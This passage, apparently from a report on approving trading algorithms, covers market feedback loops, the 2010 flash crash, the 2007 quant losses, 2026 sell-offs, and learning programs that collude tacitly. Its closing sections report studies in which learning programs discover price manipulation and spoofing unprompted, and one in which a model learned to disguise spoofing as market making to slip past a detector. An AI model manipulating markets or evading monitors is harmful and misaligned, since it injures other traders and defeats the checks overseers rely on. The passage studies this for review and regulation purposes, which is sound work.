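A firm can make a rollback safer by keeping the old version running after a release. Jane Street runs a second copy of its trade-recording system in another data centre. The copy processes the same activity and can take over if the main system fails. A broker could similarly keep version 11 running for the first few days after releasing version 12, receiving every fill but sending no orders. Version 11 would then have its own record of the fund's purchases and wouldn't depend on version 12's.

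The EU standard requires firms to plan how they will recover from failed changes, but "reinstall version 11" is a weak plan if nobody has tried it. Reviewers approved version 11 with its own records and settings, so running it with the records and settings from version 12 is a new combination. The broker can rehearse the rollback on a test system by letting version 12 buy part of an order, stopping it, starting version 11, and checking that it buys exactly the shares that remain.

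## Algorithms that pass alone and fail together

A staged release shows a firm how the market responds to its new algorithm while other firms' algorithms stay roughly the same. It can't show what will happen if a rival releases a similar algorithm next month. Prices may become unstable when several algorithms trade together, even if each one leaves them stable when it trades alone.

### Two trend-following programs

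A trend-following program buys after a price rise and sells after a fall, so its own orders push the price further in the same direction. Suppose each price move leads firm A's program to cause another move, 0.6 times as large, one minute later. If a share rises 10 cents, the program's buying adds 6 cents, then 3.6 cents, and so on. The tenth addition is only about 0.06 cents. The effect dies away, so firm A's reviewers approve the program.

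Firm B's reviewers approve a program that behaves the same way. When both programs trade the same share, each responds to the whole price move, including the part the other caused. A rise of 10 cents now leads to a further rise of 12 cents, then 14.4, and the tenth further rise is about six times the original move.

| Programs trading | Combined factor | Tenth addition to a 10-cent rise | Total rise by then |
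|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.6 | 0.06 cents | 25 cents |
| A and B | 1.2 | 62 cents | $3.22 |
| A, B and a bargain hunter with a factor of −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 cents | 33 cents |
| Two bargain hunters with factors of −0.6 | −1.2 | 62 cents, after ever larger swings up and down | 38 cents |

If n programs have factors k₁ to kₙ, a first move of x₀ leads after t steps to a move of:

xₜ = (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)ᵗ × x₀

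The moves die away only if the sum of the factors lies between −1 and 1. Firm A can measure its own factor, but the sum also depends on programs it has never seen. A stricter limit for each program would only postpone the problem, since eleven factors of 0.1 add up to 1.1. Bargain hunters, which trade against price moves, usually steady a market, but too many of them can overshoot.

Real programs hit position limits and respond differently to different moves, so the model can show whether a disturbance grows but not where it stops. Prices in a replay don't react to the program, so a replay wouldn't reveal even firm A's 0.6.

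### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. Posner, in *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, identifies the seller as Waddell & Reed, citing the New York Times.

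The company's algorithm had a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished. A sale of that size usually took about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other |
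| 2:45:28 | Buy orders fall below 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

Most of these details come from the joint report that staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published that September. According to the report, high-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the first sales but then began to resell. Their reselling raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster (CNNMoney, 2010).

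The 9% rule is nearly harmless if buyers keep what they buy. Selling 1,000 contracts adds 1,000 to the volume, so the algorithm sells 90 more a minute later, then 8 the minute after. But if each contract changes hands 12 times within the minute, those 1,000 sales add 12,000 to the volume, and the algorithm sells another 1,080. Each round of selling is then 1.08 times the last (0.09 × 12), so the selling grows even though no new buyers want to own the contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders added only about 200 contracts to their holdings during the worst 14 seconds. They traded about 135 contracts for each one they added.

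In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before, across more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they bought and sold heavily all day while holding few contracts. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sell order for 75,000. While prices fell, their trading was related to price changes in much the same way as on the previous three days. Reviewers who had watched these programs from 3 to 5 May would therefore have had little warning of the crash.

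The causes remain in dispute. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The later version makes no causal claim and describes several rival accounts. The data vendor Nanex argued that the seller's algorithm never sent orders priced to trade immediately, which would make it a less likely cause, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also suggested that the usual link between E-mini prices and those of a fund tracking the same index had broken down. The seller's whole order was less than 2% of that day's E-mini volume, so it could hardly have caused the crash alone. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

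The crash was only partly a case of sound programs failing together, because the selling algorithm had no price limit. The pension fund's algorithm also follows trading volume, but it stops buying above $25.20. A reviewer could have required a similar limit for the selling algorithm without knowing anything about other firms' programs. But testing the algorithm alone could not have shown how quickly other programs would trade its contracts among themselves.

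### Programs that learn not to compete

Programs can also cause harm together without a crash, by competing too little. Suppose two firms know that a share priced at $25 is worth $25.36, and each 1,000 shares either firm buys raises the price for both by one cent.

| | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 12,000 | 12,000 | $25.24 | $1,440 | $1,440 |
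| Both hold back | 9,000 | 9,000 | $25.18 | $1,620 | $1,620 |
| Only B holds back | 13,500 | 9,000 | $25.225 | $1,823 | $1,215 |

Two traders each earn more if both hold back from buying, but each is then tempted to buy more. Human traders would normally need an agreement to keep holding back. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs could learn to do so without one.

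They simulated a market in which two programs know an asset's true value. The other participants are a market maker, traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who respond to the price but not to news. The two programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each keeps a table that scores every possible order in every situation, and updates one score after each round:

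new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is 0.01, so each round changes a score only slightly, and ρ is 0.95, so future profits count almost as much as present ones. The programs trade at random at first and gradually shift to choosing the order with the highest score. They can't communicate and aren't given the information that they have a rival. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

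On a scale where 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel, the programs averaged about 0.75 in markets with little random trading, and their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Prices also reflected the asset's true value less accurately, and the market became less liquid.

The programs reached this result in two ways. When prices were informative, a large price move showed that someone had traded aggressively. The programs then traded aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to abandon cautious trading. When random trading dominated, the programs misjudged aggressive trades. A program that made an aggressive trade and lost money through bad luck gave that trade a low score and stopped trying it, so the score was never corrected. After a lucky profit, the program repeated the trade and corrected the score. Both programs therefore came to trade cautiously,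 and both profited as a result.

Reviewers who read either program's code would find only a rule for learning from its own profits. Testing the program against recorded prices would reveal nothing more, because the test would include no rival that learns.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. That may matter a great deal to courts, which look for communication or shared intent in competition cases, but other traders get the same worse prices whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

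A more practical objection is that the programs learn too slowly. The sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. At one round a second during US trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. But firms can train programs in simulators, where a whole experiment took the researchers at most six hours on a large computer cluster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster when setting the prices of goods.

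Other research on pricing goods suggests that collusion is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of language-model agents started colluding after about 195 rounds on average. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, no run produced lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. It also reports little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

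Researchers also disagree about why these programs keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) examined 1,024 pairs of Q-learning pricing programs and found no real punishment. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped trying lower ones. A little continued experimentation might not restore competition, however, because *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) found that cooperation can survive it.

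The trading experiment is good evidence that programs can learn to collude without being instructed to. It is only weak evidence that they are colluding now, because real markets have many kinds of algorithms, and variety seems to make collusion harder.

### Markets of language models

But variety can make bubbles more likely. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known experiment with language models in place of people. Six traders forecast an asset's price over 50 rounds, and higher forecasts pushed up the price. The asset was worth 60, and the researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

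Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed perfectly when it traded only with copies of itself, forecasting 60 every time. The researchers then put six different models in one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading with their own copies, but about half of the 50 mixed runs produced one. In another test, the researchers placed Gemini among five copies of a model that tends to form bubbles. Gemini soon stopped forecasting 60 and began to predict what the others would do, which earned it more than they made and worsened the price swings. Following the trend was a sensible way to earn more among those models, but reviewers who tested Gemini only with its own copies would not have seen it do this.

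Models may also make the same mistakes at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of their trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If N traders each have such errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two is r, the variance of their average error is:

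(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was about 0.010. Averaging ten of these traders would reduce the variance only to about 0.011, compared with about 0.002 if they were independent. More capable models had more similar errors, and models from different companies were not clearly more independent than models from the same company.

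Ross and colleagues then simulated a market and gave every language-model trader false commentary claiming that the asset's stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower value, which makes this result less surprising. Testing a single model with the same commentary would probably have exposed the weakness, but the simulation also shows that traders' errors won't cancel out if they all read the same news.

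### When interaction steadies prices

Many economists would expect algorithms to steady prices more often than they disturb them, because anyone who notices a share trading below its value can profit by buying it. The same experiments offer some support. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders with language models and gave them accurate information, each increase in the proportion of models brought prices closer to true value. In the experiment that Saxena and colleagues repeated, five of six groups of people had formed bubbles, while several models formed none when trading with copies of themselves. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did. The flash crash ended within minutes once buyers returned.

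This evidence fits the feedback model, in which a bargain hunter brought the combined factor down from 1.2 to 0.7. But a reviewer can't count on bargain hunters being there, particularly in a panic. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the case for markets correcting individual mistakes depends on those mistakes being independent, and the mistakes of similarly trained algorithms may not be.

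### Who would have to reveal what

A firm can usefully test several copies of its program together in a simulated market without disclosing anything to others. Two copies of firm A's trend follower would show the factor of 1.2 immediately. But the test would miss Gemini's behaviour, because Gemini was perfectly stable among its own copies.

A shared test market for many firms' programs, like the mandatory simulations that Raschner considers, would catch more. Each firm would have to hand over a working copy with its current settings. Firms have good reason to resist even if nobody else can read the code, because a rival could send orders to the copy, learn how it responds and exploit this in the real market. Firms might therefore submit tamer versions, as some reportedly did to pass conformance tests.

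The number of combinations is also a problem, since 100 programs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Running each combination once without a failure would be weak evidence that it is safe, because in the mixed markets that Saxena and colleagues studied, a single run had almost an even chance of showing no bubble.

Regulators could instead simulate the whole market from firms' reports, which would require less disclosure. Each firm might report its positions and how much it would buy or sell if prices fell by 1%, 5% or 10%, and the regulator would add up the answers. Ross and colleagues call for audits of how correlated trading models' behaviour is, and suggest that firms might have to disclose which models they use. Firms would worry about leaks, because a list of prices at which a fund must sell is valuable to anyone who can push prices to those levels. They would also ask what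 happens when the total is too high. If firms A and B each have a factor of 0.6, neither has broken a rule, and the regulator has no obvious basis for deciding which must change its program.

Such reports would also leave out responses that nobody asked about. The company selling E-minis in 2010 could have truthfully reported that its algorithm would not sell faster if the price fell, since the algorithm responded only to trading volume.

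Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, don't require firms to reveal their strategies. The exchange that runs the E-mini market had one that paused trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders threatened to push the price too far. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. In the feedback model, a pause doesn't change the trend followers' factor of 1.2, so it works only if enough bargain hunters arrive before trading resumes.

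Trading firms dislike pauses because a pause can leave them with half-finished hedges. Traders who see a pause coming may rush to sell before it starts, and stopping one market can send sellers to another. In 2010, many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

Circuit breakers also respond only to large price moves. They would not stop programs that have learned not to compete, because those programs make prices move too little. A breaker tied to a share index would not have prevented the losses of August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies lost money together while the index moved much less.

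## August 2007: strategies that worked as written and lost together

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable computer-driven hedge funds suffered the worst losses in their history, although the S&P 500 rose by about 1.5%. Press reports the following week put the funds' losses for the month so far at between 5% and 30%. No fault in the funds' software has come to light, and the programs appear to have traded as their designers intended. The funds lost money because other funds held similar positions and sold them at the same time.

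### Buying yesterday's losers

Most of the funds were market-neutral, meaning they balanced shares they expected to rise against an equal value of shares they expected to fall. A fund bets on a fall by selling short, which involves borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has dropped. If the whole market falls 2%, the fund loses 2% on the shares it owns and gains 2% on the ones it has sold short.

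A simple strategy of this kind buys recent losers and sells recent winners short. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, studied a version that sets the position in each of N shares every day:

position in a share = −(1/N) × (its return yesterday − the average return of all N shares yesterday)

Suppose four shares returned 3%, 1%, −1% and −3% yesterday. With $100 on each side, the fund sells short $75 of the first and $25 of the second, and buys $25 of the third and $75 of the fourth. If each share reverses a tenth of its move today, the fund makes 50 cents.

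Prices often reverse a little, since a share may have fallen only because someone was selling it in a hurry. The fund buys from that seller, much as a market maker would, and profits when the price rebounds. But if the seller is still selling the next day, the price keeps falling and the fund loses money.

### How borrowing turns a small loss into a forced sale

The strategy became less profitable as more money competed for the same reversals. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, which ignores trading costs, the strategy's average daily return fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. Meanwhile, the average fund in the relevant categories of one hedge-fund database grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007.

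Funds could make up for shrinking returns by borrowing. Khandani and Lo measure leverage as the total value of a fund's positions, bought and sold short, divided by its own capital. A fund with $100 million bought, $100 million sold short and $100 million of capital has leverage of 2:1. If it has $25 million of capital instead, its leverage is 8:1, and every gain or loss is four times as large relative to its capital. Matching the returns of 1998 would have taken leverage of nearly 8:1 in 2006 and nearly 9:1 in 2007.

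Suppose the fund with $25 million of capital loses 1% on its $100 million book. The loss is $1 million, or 4% of its capital, which leaves $24 million supporting positions of $200 million. If its lender allows no more than 8:1, the fund must cut its positions to $192 million. Each dollar lost forces it to close about eight dollars of positions, compared with two dollars for a fund at 2:1. To close them, it sells shares it owns and buys back shares it has sold short, which moves prices against every other fund with the same positions.

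### The week of 6 August

Hedge funds keep their trading records secret, so Khandani and Lo ran the simple strategy on more than 3,600 US shares to see what a typical fund might have experienced.

| August 2007 | Strategy at 2:1 | Strategy at 8:1 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% | +2.42% |
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% | +0.62% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% | +1.44% |
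| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% | +0.04% |

Nothing looked wrong on Monday evening. On Tuesday the strategy lost more than twice its usual daily movement while the wider market rose. Wednesday's loss was far larger, and many funds probably cut their positions before Thursday's opening, by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. That selling would have added to Thursday's losses, when the wider market fell too. Most of the loss reversed on Friday.

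A fund's result for the week depended heavily on whether it could hold its positions through Friday. By Thursday's close, the fund with $25 million of capital would have lost $6.85 million, and its leverage would have risen to 11:1 without any new borrowing. If its lender had let it keep all its positions, it would have regained $5.92 million on Friday and finished the four days less than 4% down. Cutting its leverage back to 8:1 on Thursday night would have left it 10% down, and closing all its positions would have left it 27% down.

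Real funds suffered losses of this size. According to newspaper reports that Khandani and Lo quote, a fund at Highbridge had lost 18% for the month by the Wednesday, and one at Goldman Sachs lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The simulated loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations. If returns followed a bell curve, a loss that large would happen about once in 800 billion years, so it is much more likely that the risk models were wrong.

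### Evidence that someone sold a large portfolio

Khandani and Lo inferred that a bank's trading desk or a fund with many strategies had most likely sold one or more large market-neutral portfolios quickly because it needed cash after losses on mortgages. Three of their measurements support this. The losses began while the wider market was rising. They were heaviest in medium-sized companies, where market-neutral funds probably traded most, since the largest companies offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade in bulk. Prices also rebounded, as they tend to when the seller needed cash rather than was reacting to bad news about the companies.

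In a second paper with the same main title, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They ranked shares by five common measures, such as a company's accounting value relative to its share price. In early August these rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in trading activity between shares, compared with less than 5% before July, so the shares that computer-driven funds would especially like or dislike were trading unusually heavily. They traced bursts of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and to the morning of Monday 6 August, when the daily simulation had still shown a gain.

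Khandani and Lo also simulated a market maker that held its positions for five minutes at a time. It made steady profits in July but lost money every trading day from 6 to 13 August. They suspect that hedge funds acting as market makers expected such losses and withdrew from the market starting on 8 August, which left fewer buyers for what other funds were selling. In the published version (Khandani and Lo, 2011), they keep this explanation and report signs that funds continued reducing their positions until the end of 2007.

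The trading data include prices, sizes and times but not the sellers' names. The large sale, the mortgage losses behind it and the market makers' withdrawal are therefore inferences, which Khandani and Lo call tentative and speculative. The losses also depend on which shares are included. When Khandani and Lo ran the daily strategy on the 1,500 companies in a standard index, it lost 3.99% on the Thursday instead of 2.86%.

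They also offer a rival explanation. Several managers may have separately decided to borrow less because credit markets looked dangerous, without realising how many others held the same shares. In that case, nobody was forced to sell at first. The selling may also have been fairly modest, with the market makers' withdrawal causing most of the losses. All of these explanations would produce losses followed by a rebound, so the price data can't show which is right. A permanent breakdown of the strategy fits much less well, because the strategy soon resumed its earlier gains.

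### What a release test could have found

This strategy would have passed ordinary tests, since the simulated version made money on average in every year from 1995 to 2006. A test on a past crisis would also have been reassuring. In August and September 1998, when forced selling of bonds brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, the strategy lost 1.62% on its worst day and gained 6.59% the next. Its past returns included no run of losses like that of August 2007, so they gave reviewers little basis for expecting one.

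A reviewer could still have asked what would happen if other funds suddenly sold the same portfolio. Suppose the fund spreads the $100 million on each side over 500 shares, with $200,000 in each. Each share trades $50 million a day and typically moves 2%. If rivals with identical positions close them all in one day, the square-root law gives a rough estimate of the damage. With the law's constant, Y, at 0.5, rivals who together hold as much as the fund would move each price by 0.5 × 2% × √($200,000/$50 million), or about 0.06%. Larger holdings would do more damage:

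| Rivals' positions as a multiple of the fund's | Price move against the fund on each side | Loss at 2:1 | Loss at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 0.32% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 400 | 1.26% | 2.5% | 10.1% |

The fund's staff can measure everything in this calculation except the multiple in the first column, which matters most. They would also need to know how much rivals had borrowed, which determines how soon those rivals would have to sell. A lender that finances many funds has some of this information, but Khandani and Lo doubted that anyone could collect all of it without more regulation.

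Reviewers could have limited the fund's leverage without knowing anything about rivals. Halving it to 4:1 would have reduced the loss from Tuesday to Thursday from 27% to about 14%. But it would also have roughly halved the profit in ordinary weeks, and investors may move their money to a fund that borrows more. Khandani and Lo point out that all funds would be safer if they all borrowed less, but each would then be tempted to borrow more while the others held back.

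Reviewers should also be wary of rules that make the program sell after a loss, even if such a rule looks prudent for a single fund. If fifty funds all halve their positions after losing 10%, the first one's selling can push the next over its own limit. This resembles the feedback between programs in the flash crash, but takes days instead of minutes. A kill switch doesn't solve this, because it leaves the fund's loans in place.

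### Crowding or a change in market conditions?

Computer-driven funds struggled again in 2009, but apparently for a different reason. *The Nature of Alpha* (2011) connects those losses with the US Federal Reserve's programme of buying bonds to support the economy. Shares in weak, risky companies soared in the recovery that followed, and many slower-moving strategies had sold such shares short to balance their portfolios. On this account, the change in the market would have hurt those strategies even if rival funds had not been selling. In August 2007 the main problem was crowding, and the shares were worth about as much on Friday as on Monday.

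A fund can prepare for crowding by holding smaller positions, borrowing less and arranging loans that its lender can't withdraw at short notice. It may not need to change its model. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, positions based on Wednesday's prices and held for five days earned 8.2% without extra leverage. But if market conditions have changed, waiting adds to the losses, and the fund has to revise or retire the model. A revised model needs new tests and a new approval.

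The two are hard to tell apart while the losses are happening. Staff can look for news that would explain the price moves, and for unusually heavy trading in the shares that similar funds hold. But a rise in the shares that funds had sold short doesn't distinguish them, because it happened in both 2007 and 2009. A quick rebound is the best evidence of crowding, but a fund that has already sold its positions misses the gains. The two can also occur together. *The Nature of Alpha* argues that managers who believe they are hedged borrow too much, so even a modest change in conditions can force them to sell.

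### Attempts to measure crowding

Crowding is hard to define because every purchase is also someone else's sale. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) examines whether the balance of buying and selling follows the signals that a well-known strategy would use. Its estimates of trading costs suggest that the simplest such strategies had little room left for more money. *Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) instead builds networks from investors' unusually large and small holdings and scores each share by its place in them. On average, the most crowded fifth of shares did worse than the rest.

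A reviewer might learn from either method that a new strategy overlaps with many others, but not how much the other investors have borrowed or when they will sell. Acting on the warning can also be costly, because a fund that leaves a crowded trade has to sell what the others hold. If many funds act on the same warning, they may cause the sell-off they were trying to avoid.

Something like this may have happened in July 2025. Goldman Sachs, which lends to many hedge funds and sees their positions, reported that computer-driven funds were losing money as they tried to leave crowded trades, particularly short sales of shares whose prices were rising (Reuters, *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years*, 2025). The funds were then down 3.6% for the month. *How hedge funds performed in turbulent July* (Mackenzie and Mandl, 2025) reports that they recovered about half of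 their losses after 25 July and finished the month down 2%. Stock pickers made money that month by joining crowded trades, so a fund that avoids all crowded trades can miss good profits.

The losses of July 2025 were much smaller and slower than those of August 2007. One large fund, run by Qube Research & Technologies, did worse than average, falling 4.5% according to Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025). Perhaps funds had learned to borrow less, or perhaps nobody had to sell a very large portfolio in a hurry. The monthly returns aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

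### The sell-offs of 2026

Computer-driven funds did relatively well in March 2026, when the war in Iran shook markets. Stock pickers lost just over 5% on average that month, according to investingLive's *Hedge funds suffer worst drawdown since 2022 as volatility hits markets* (2026). The shock changed market conditions for everyone but evidently hurt some strategies more than others.

Between 22 June and early July, computer-driven funds lost a quarter of their gains for the year, which fell from 14.4% to 10.8%. In *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, Mackenzie and Cooper report that the funds' losses came from bets against some of the most crowded parts of the market. Stock pickers meanwhile rushed to sell AI-related shares, and hedge funds' leverage fell to its lowest level in a year. Lower leverage would have been more useful before the losses. When leverage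 falls because funds are selling after a loss, the fall is part of the process that caused the losses in 2007.

On 15 October 2026, computer-driven funds had a loss of 3.7 standard deviations, their worst day since 19 August, as worries spread about how companies would pay for AI. Xu (许, 2026), in *今年第三次！对冲基金重现“疫情以来罕见同步暴跌”，量化基金遭遇8月以来最惨一日*, describes a pattern like that of 2007. The shares that hedge funds most commonly owned fell, while those they had most commonly sold short rose. Goldman's staff took this as a sign that funds were cutting both sides of their portfolios. The positions on Goldman's books still totalled 310% of its clients' capital. That is well below 8:1, but it is an average over many kinds of fund, and some may have far more leverage.

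A Goldman analyst drew much the same distinction as the one between 2007 and 2009. The analyst attributed July's sell-off to funds clearing out crowded positions, but thought October's also reflected real doubts about whether AI spending could continue, which made it harder for risk managers to wait for a rebound. An index of market-neutral share funds lost 2.48% that month, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87%, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*. Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility* reports that sharp price swings were still triggering further selling by computer-driven strategies in late November.

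Diversifying across types of fund helped less than investors might have expected. From the pandemic until the end of 2025, stock pickers, computer-driven funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8% on the same day. They did so three times in 2026, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). Goldman's staff called these once-in-five-years events and concluded that the industry's risk models underestimate extreme losses. If such days came independently and once every five years on average, the chance of three or more in ten months would be about one in 1,500. But forced selling makes bad days more likely to follow one another, and funds that hold the same shares don't lose independently. A reviewer who sets a leverage limit from a fund's own past returns will therefore tend to set it too high.

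## Approval of systems that learn or write their own strategies

Release approval relies on a program staying the same until someone changes it. Some trading systems now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a developer wrote, and some keep changing after release. What a person can approve depends on how the system changes.

| System | What a person approves | Condition that weakens most |
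|---|---|---|
| Model trained once and frozen | The weights | Reviewers understand the program |
| Model retrained on a schedule | The training procedure, and the tests each version must pass | Changes come back for approval |
| Program that learns while trading | The starting weights, the learning rule and the objective | The program that runs is the one reviewers approved |
| Language-model agent | The model, its instructions and its permissions | Testing would expose the behaviour that matters |

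Suppose the pension fund's broker replaces the rule that sets the pace of buying with a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that depend on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on past data. If the broker freezes the weights after training, it can hash the file and check that every server runs the approved version, as it would with ordinary code. But nobody can work out from reading a million weights what the network will do when a price feed stops, so whoever approves it has to rely almost entirely on tests.

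If the broker retrains the network every weekend, it can put each version through a full approval or approve the training procedure once. If it approves only the procedure, nobody approves the new weights before they are used on Monday, and automatic tests have to catch the problems reviewers would otherwise look for, including small recalibrations that add up to a large change. If each new version has a 1% chance of a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of releasing at least one faulty version in a year is about 41%.

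A program that learns while trading changes far more often. If each of the four algorithms in Beason and Wahal's study had updated itself after every child order, it would have gone through almost 60,000 versions a day. Reviewers can approve the first version and the objective, the quantity the program learns to increase, such as profit.

A language-model agent repeatedly prompts a model such as GPT or Claude for its next action and carries it out, for example by placing an order or writing and running a new strategy. Even if the model's weights are frozen, the agent's actions depend on its instructions and the news it receives, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. If the firm rents the model and the supplier later replaces it, the approved version may no longer be available.

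### Manipulation that nobody programmed

Programs that learn from their own profits can learn to manipulate prices as well as to collude. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) simulated a market in which 900 traders bought or sold one share at a time, partly according to the share's true value and partly by following trends. Mizuta added a learning trader that had 800 chances to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing, and gave it no strategy. The search for a profitable strategy started with 10,000 random sequences of trades. It kept the 400 most profitable, combined and randomly altered them to make new ones, and repeated this for 1,500 generations.

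The best sequence bought heavily at first, which started a price rise. Trend followers kept the price rising after the program slowed its buying, and the program then sold at the higher prices. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that did not react to the program, as in a backtest, the program just bought shares that were trading below their value.

This result is a problem for testers who prefer a simulated market that reacts to trades over a replay of recorded prices, because a learning program that trains in a reactive market can discover that pushing prices is profitable. A program trained on recorded prices could make the same discovery after release if it keeps learning, because the real market also reacts to trades.

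Mizuta ran the whole search only once. The traders in it behaved identically in every repetition unless the program's own trades affected them, and the maximum weight they could give to trends was 100 times the maximum they could give to true value. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn manipulation, but not how easily it would do so in a real market.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) studied spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. A spoofer who owns shares might place large bids just below the market price. Other traders see what looks like demand and bid higher. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the original bids.

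Byrd's simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the orders waiting in the order book. Byrd added a program that was rewarded for profit and learned through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the collusion experiment. A separate detector, trained on a hand-written spoofing program, scored how closely the learning program's behaviour resembled spoofing.

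| Program | Average daily profit | Spoofing score (0 to 1) | Average daily loss per fast trader, excluding the fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest strategy, written by hand | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Learner that can only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Learner that can also place and cancel waiting bids | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| The same learner, steered by the detector | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

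The unrestricted learner learned to spoof on its own. To steer it away from spoofing, Byrd had the detector score each possible action together with the program's recent ones, and made the program less likely to choose actions that would look like spoofing. Another version reduced the program's reward instead, so that a $1,000 profit with a spoofing score of 0.8 counted as $200. This version earned almost as much as the steered learner in the table.

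Byrd concludes that the steered programs learned to profit without spoofing, but the last column leaves some doubt. Fast traders lost about 47 times as much alongside the steered learner as alongside the one that could not place waiting bids. The steered learner may have found legitimate uses for such bids, or forms of spoofing that the detector had never seen. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a model learned to disguise its spoofing as market making.

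The law may not fill this gap. US law defines spoofing as placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, and Byrd notes that official guidance excludes reckless trading from the offence. A firm whose program learned to spoof by accident might therefore not have broken the ban.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) found that a program learned in only 500 practice rounds to buy in 20 steps and then sell everything at once at a profit. The strategy was profitable because, in the paper's model market, an order ten times as large moved the price only about 1.26 times as far. But the reward formula favoured buying and the rules forced a sale at the end, so the program had less of the strategy to discover for itself. At the highest volatility tested, taken from Microsoft's shares, the program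 made no statistically significant profit.

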